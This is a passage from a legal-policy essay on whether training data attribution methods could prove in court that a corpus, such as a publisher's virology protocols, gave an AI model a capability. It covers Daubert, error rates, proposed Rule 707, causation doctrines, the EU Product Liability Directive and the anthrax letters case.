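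The error rate is a bigger problem. The LDS measures only how well a method ranks subsets of data, whereas a court would want to know how often the method attributes a capability to a corpus that contributed nothing and how often it misses one that mattered. Measuring this would take many removal tests, which researchers have run only on small models or over short training runs. For membership tests, Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider can't measure the false positive rate.

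Attribution also lacks agreed standards. Forensic DNA laboratories follow written standards for running a test and reporting a match, but no comparable standard specifies how large an influence score must be for a corpus to count as a source.

General acceptance matters most in states such as New York and Illinois, which still follow a 1923 decision that made it the main test for new scientific techniques. Machine learning researchers widely accept retraining as the check on an attribution estimate. An expert would find it much harder to testify that researchers accept a particular estimate as a substitute for retraining, because Schoenegger and Roth found that different kinds of methods produced mostly unrelated rankings.

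*Daubert* also requires the evidence to fit the question. In the Court's example, an astronomer's evidence about the phase of the moon could help show that a certain night was dark, but evidence that the moon was full wouldn't help show that someone behaved irrationally that night, unless there was good reason to believe that a full moon has that effect. Evidence that the protocols raised a virology score would fit a dispute about virology scores, but in a dispute about a weapon, the expert would also have to connect the score to real help with making one.

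A removal test would probably do better than an influence score under most of these factors, and a judge can follow the logic of training a model with and without a collection of training data. An expert who had used influence scores to choose the collection could ask the court to rely only on the retraining results.

One court, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, has already seen a measurement of what a single book contributed as training data, but its ruling didn't depend on whether that measurement was reliable.

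### What an error rate means for one accused publisher

Suppose researchers had measured an attribution test's error rates and found that it flags 80 percent of the corpora that contributed to an ability and 5 percent of those that didn't. A regulator runs the test on 1,000 corpora, of which 10 contributed. It flags 8 of the 10 and about 50 of the other 990, so only about 14 percent of the flagged corpora contributed.

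The jury needs to know the chance that a flagged corpus didn't contribute, which here is 86 percent. The test's 5 percent error rate is the chance that it flags a corpus that didn't contribute. A lawyer who told the jury that this error rate means a 95 percent chance that the flagged publisher's data contributed would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy.

The test still provides useful evidence. It is 16 times as likely to flag a contributing corpus as a non-contributing one (80 divided by 5), so a flag multiplies the odds by 16. How much that proves depends on the other evidence:

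| Chance that the corpus contributed, before the test | Chance after the test flags it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% |

A regulator who found the protocols by scanning 1,000 corpora would start on the first row. One who already had good reason to suspect them, such as the model's use of the publisher's unusual names for laboratory steps, might start on the second or third. An expert should therefore tell the court how many corpora the regulator tested and why it chose them.

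Running a second method might help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, flags from both would raise the chance from 1 percent to 72 percent. Related methods make similar mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

Measuring even these error rates requires deciding how much a corpus must change a virology score to count as contributing, since almost any corpus might change it slightly. A cutoff of a tenth of a point might give a far longer list of true sources than a cutoff of five points, and the same test would have different error rates under each.

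### Rule 707 and evidence without an expert

Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies. In an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School argues that there is a gap when an ordinary witness repeats an AI system's conclusion. No evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. In the protocols case, an inspector might testify that she asked the model where it had learned a technique and it named the publisher. A technician might print a ranking from attribution software without knowing how the software works.

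Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

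Furman reports that most commenters thought "machine-generated" covered too much. A few saw no problem yet for a new rule to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, because parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared the rule would encourage parties to leave out experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replying that the existing rules already allow this.

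On May 7, 2026, the committee revised the draft but decided not to recommend action on it until it had heard from technology experts. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice to the other side. Ordinarily, an expert would have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and a judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

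The committee scheduled that discussion for October. The question was whether the rule and a separate draft on deepfakes were needed at all (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). The committee met in Boston on October 15 and began with a panel on deepfakes that included staff from OpenAI and Meta (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Coverage focused on the panelists' warnings about fake images, and it's unclear what the committee will do about Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that, as of May, the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form.

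The draft may still be useful to judges, because its explanatory note lists checks that also apply to an expert's software. They include whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce the result. A developer that had deleted its checkpoints would do badly on records and reproducibility. The note also mentions whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. Anyone can inspect open-source attribution software, but only the developer may have the model and data needed to run it.

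The note advises judges to reject most processes that nobody can explain, unless validation studies show a low error rate. It's hard to say whether attribution is such a process. An expert can write out the formula for an influence function, but its inputs come from a model with billions of parameters that nobody can fully explain. The argument would probably be about validation.

Bellin instead proposes treating an AI system's statements as hearsay. A witness generally can't repeat what another person said outside court to prove that it was true, though there are many exceptions. The inspector's testimony about the model's answer would then face the same obstacle. The committee thought the present hearsay rule probably didn't apply, because it is designed to protect cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. In this case, I think the lack of cross-examination is a reason for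 caution about the testimony, whichever rule a court uses. A language model can name a plausible source for what it knows without having any record of where it learned it.

### But-for cause, shared causes and substantial factors

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This resembles a removal test, but a court removes only the wrongful conduct, which may be just part of what the defendant did. Suppose the publisher's mistake was to sell its protocols without checking who the buyer was. If the developer would have passed the check, it would have trained on the protocols anyway, and the mistake made no difference. Retraining the model without the protocols would measure the effect of the protocols, but the court needs to know the effect of the missing check.

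The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm. In a Minnesota case from 1920, a fire started by a railroad's engine merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The court let the jury hold the railroad liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even though the other fire might have destroyed the property alone. American law now generally treats both fires in such a case as causes.

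The two archives with the same virology papers are like the two fires. Removing only one changes nothing, but the law could treat both as causes of the ability. To establish this, an expert would have to train one model without the first archive, one without the second, and one without either. The two archives that depend on each other don't raise this problem, because each passes the but-for test.

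Other courts ask whether the defendant's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California uses this test for asbestos, where a worker with cancer may have inhaled fibers from dozens of products and nobody can say which ones caused it. The worker can win by showing that a product contributed meaningfully to the total dose, and therefore to the risk. This test might suit a capability that a model learned from many sources.

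No number separates a substantial factor from a trivial one. Adding six points to a virology score might count as substantial, but one novel's effect on a benchmark almost certainly wouldn't. A jury could use a Shapley value to see how large one supplier's share was, but it would still have to decide how large a share has to be before the supplier should pay for an injury. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, abandoned the phrase "substantial factor" because it mixed up whether something was a cause with how much it mattered.

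Richard Wright, a legal scholar, proposed a more exact test in 1985, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Suppose any 1,000 web pages about a virus are enough to teach a model a fact, and the training data has 5,000 such pages. No page is necessary, but each one belongs to some set of 1,000 that would fall short without it, so all 5,000 are causes under Wright's test. That seems right as a description, but a court would then have 5,000 potential defendants and would need some other reason to excuse most of them.

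Sometimes a claimant knows what kind of product caused the harm but can't identify the maker. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her illness on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, which many companies had sold. California's Supreme Court allowed her to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A court could similarly divide liability among sellers of interchangeable protocols, perhaps by the amount of text each supplied. But several other states have rejected market-share liability. The California ruling also assumed that each woman's mother had taken one company's pills, whereas a model may have learned from all the sellers.

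### From the training data to an injury

All of these tests concern the harm itself, and a benchmark score isn't a harm. Someone injured in an attack who sued the publisher over its protocols would have to prove a chain of facts:

1. The developer trained the model on the protocols.
2. The protocols contributed to the model's ability.
3. The model used that ability to help the attacker.
4. The attack would have failed, or done less damage, without that help.
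5. The attack caused the claimant's injury.

Attribution bears mainly on the second step. The third may be easier to prove if the developer kept logs of the attacker's conversations. Doubt about any step weakens the whole case. If the last step were certain and the other four each had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 24 percent. American courts don't usually ask juries to multiply probabilities like this, and legal scholars have argued for decades about whether they should.

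For the fourth step, the only evidence available may be about a group of people. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges required the families to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If something multiplies a risk by *R*, it accounts for (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases, which is more than half only if *R* is above 2. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a task. Even ignoring the wide uncertainty in that estimate, the models would account for only 29 percent of those people's successes. The protocols' share would presumably be smaller. Not every court applies the doubling rule, and newer models might meet it.

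The claimant would also have to show that the publisher was at fault or had a legal duty to prevent the harm. American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for what readers do with information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and that product liability law did not cover the ideas in it.

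In 1997, a different appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A company selling ordinary laboratory protocols is much more like the mushroom publisher, no matter how high an influence score its collection receives.

Suing the developer could be simpler. The claimant would need to show that the model helped the attacker, but not where the model had learned to do so. The source would matter only if the claimant argued that the developer chose its data carelessly. Showing that the model contributed to an attack may still not be enough. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their platforms, because it required something closer to conscious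 participation in the wrongdoing.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier to prove. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, so models already on sale by then remain under the old rules. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

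A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. Proof of negligence isn't required. A person who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The directive also tells courts to presume part of the claim in several situations, unless the company proves otherwise:

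- If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

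The directive's introductory text gives the example of a claimant who must explain the inner workings of an AI system to illustrate such complexity. Someone injured by a model's advice might therefore win without any attribution evidence. But the presumptions only cover the link between a defect in the model and the damage, so the regulator couldn't use them to show that the protocols in the training data gave the model its ability.

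The publisher may be outside the directive, because the directive's introductory text says that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. A claimant might argue that the protocols were a component of the model, since components can be intangible. I doubt this argument would succeed, because accepting it would turn much of the information used to train a model into a product.

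The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't used solely for work. It doesn't cover a government's emergency costs or an author's lost royalties. An attacker's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the company's liability to the victim. The claimant would still have to show that the model was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and courts haven't settled how that standard applies to deliberate misuse of a general-purpose model.

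If a developer had to compensate a victim, it might try to recover the money from a data supplier. Attribution could matter more in that dispute than in the victim's own claim, though the contract between the two companies might already settle who pays.

### The anthrax letters

Investigators have tried before to use new science to trace a dangerous material to its source. In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of Ames, the strain used in the letters, from laboratories that kept it.

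Microbiologists noticed that spores from the letters produced a few unusual colonies. They found the mutations responsible and developed tests for four of them. Only a handful of the FBI's samples tested positive for all four, and investigators connected these to a single flask, RMR-1029, at an Army laboratory in Maryland. The Justice Department said the flask had been conclusively identified as the parent of the spores. Bruce Ivins, the scientist who looked after it, killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the evidence never went before a jury.

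At the FBI's request, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the science. Its 2011 report found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask, RMR-1029, being the source but did not prove it. The science alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in other laboratories' cultures, and the FBI hadn't done enough to rule this out. The tests could also miss a mutation, since even repeated samples from RMR-1029 did not always test positive for all four mutations. A negative result from another flask was therefore weak evidence that it was not the source.

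Training data attribution has similar problems. Two archives can contain the same facts, just as two cultures can develop the same mutation, and a method can miss a corpus that contributed to the capability. Someone had also grown at least one further batch of spores between the flask and the letters, much as a developer might train a student model on a teacher model's outputs.

The anthrax investigators had an easier task in one way than anyone tracing a model's ability in virology, which may have thousands of sources. Every spore had a parent, so there was a true answer to where the spores came from, even if nobody could prove it.

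The flask was still an excellent lead because it narrowed a search across many laboratories to the people who could have obtained material from one source. The FBI then looked at evidence such as who had worked alone late at night before the mailings. The National Research Council took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. A regulator could similarly use a ranking of corpora to choose whose purchase records and emails to read first.

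### An inquiry, a civil claim and a criminal charge

An attribution result could be more than enough to start an investigation but far too little for a conviction. The table uses American standards.

| Proceeding | What the government or claimant has to show | How attribution could help |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's inquiry | A lawful purpose and a relevant request | An influence ranking can suggest which corpora to ask about |
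| Civil claim | Each element is more likely than not | A removal test can support one link in the causal chain |
| Criminal charge | Every element beyond reasonable doubt, usually including intent | A removal test can support other evidence about what the accused did and knew |

The Supreme Court held in 1950 that a US agency can investigate on a suspicion, or simply to check that a company is obeying the law. A ranking that is right 14 percent of the time could justify asking for records, as long as answering wouldn't burden the companies too much. It couldn't justify a penalty, because an agency generally has to meet the same standard of proof as a civil claimant to impose one after a formal hearing.

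Courts can be wary of bare statistics, even though the civil standard of "more likely than not" suggests that any probability above 50 percent is enough. In a 1945 Massachusetts case, a bus had forced a driver off the road at night, and she sued the company that ran the only licensed bus line on that street. The court ruled that this evidence was not enough because it showed only that the bus was probably the company's. A judge might react similarly to a claim based only on the fact that one publisher supplied 80 percent of the virology text. A removal test is better evidence because it measures how that publisher's text affected a model.

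In a criminal case, proving a partial contribution may not be enough. *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned a man who died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. A federal law imposed a minimum of 20 years in prison if death resulted from the drug. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but couldn't say that the man would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that contributing wasn't enough under that law, at least where the heroin would not have been fatal by itself. Under a similar law, a prosecutor would have the same problem if the best evidence was that a model scored 80 with the protocols and 74 without them. The prosecutor could argue that the protocols contributed to the capability, but not that the model would have lacked it without them.
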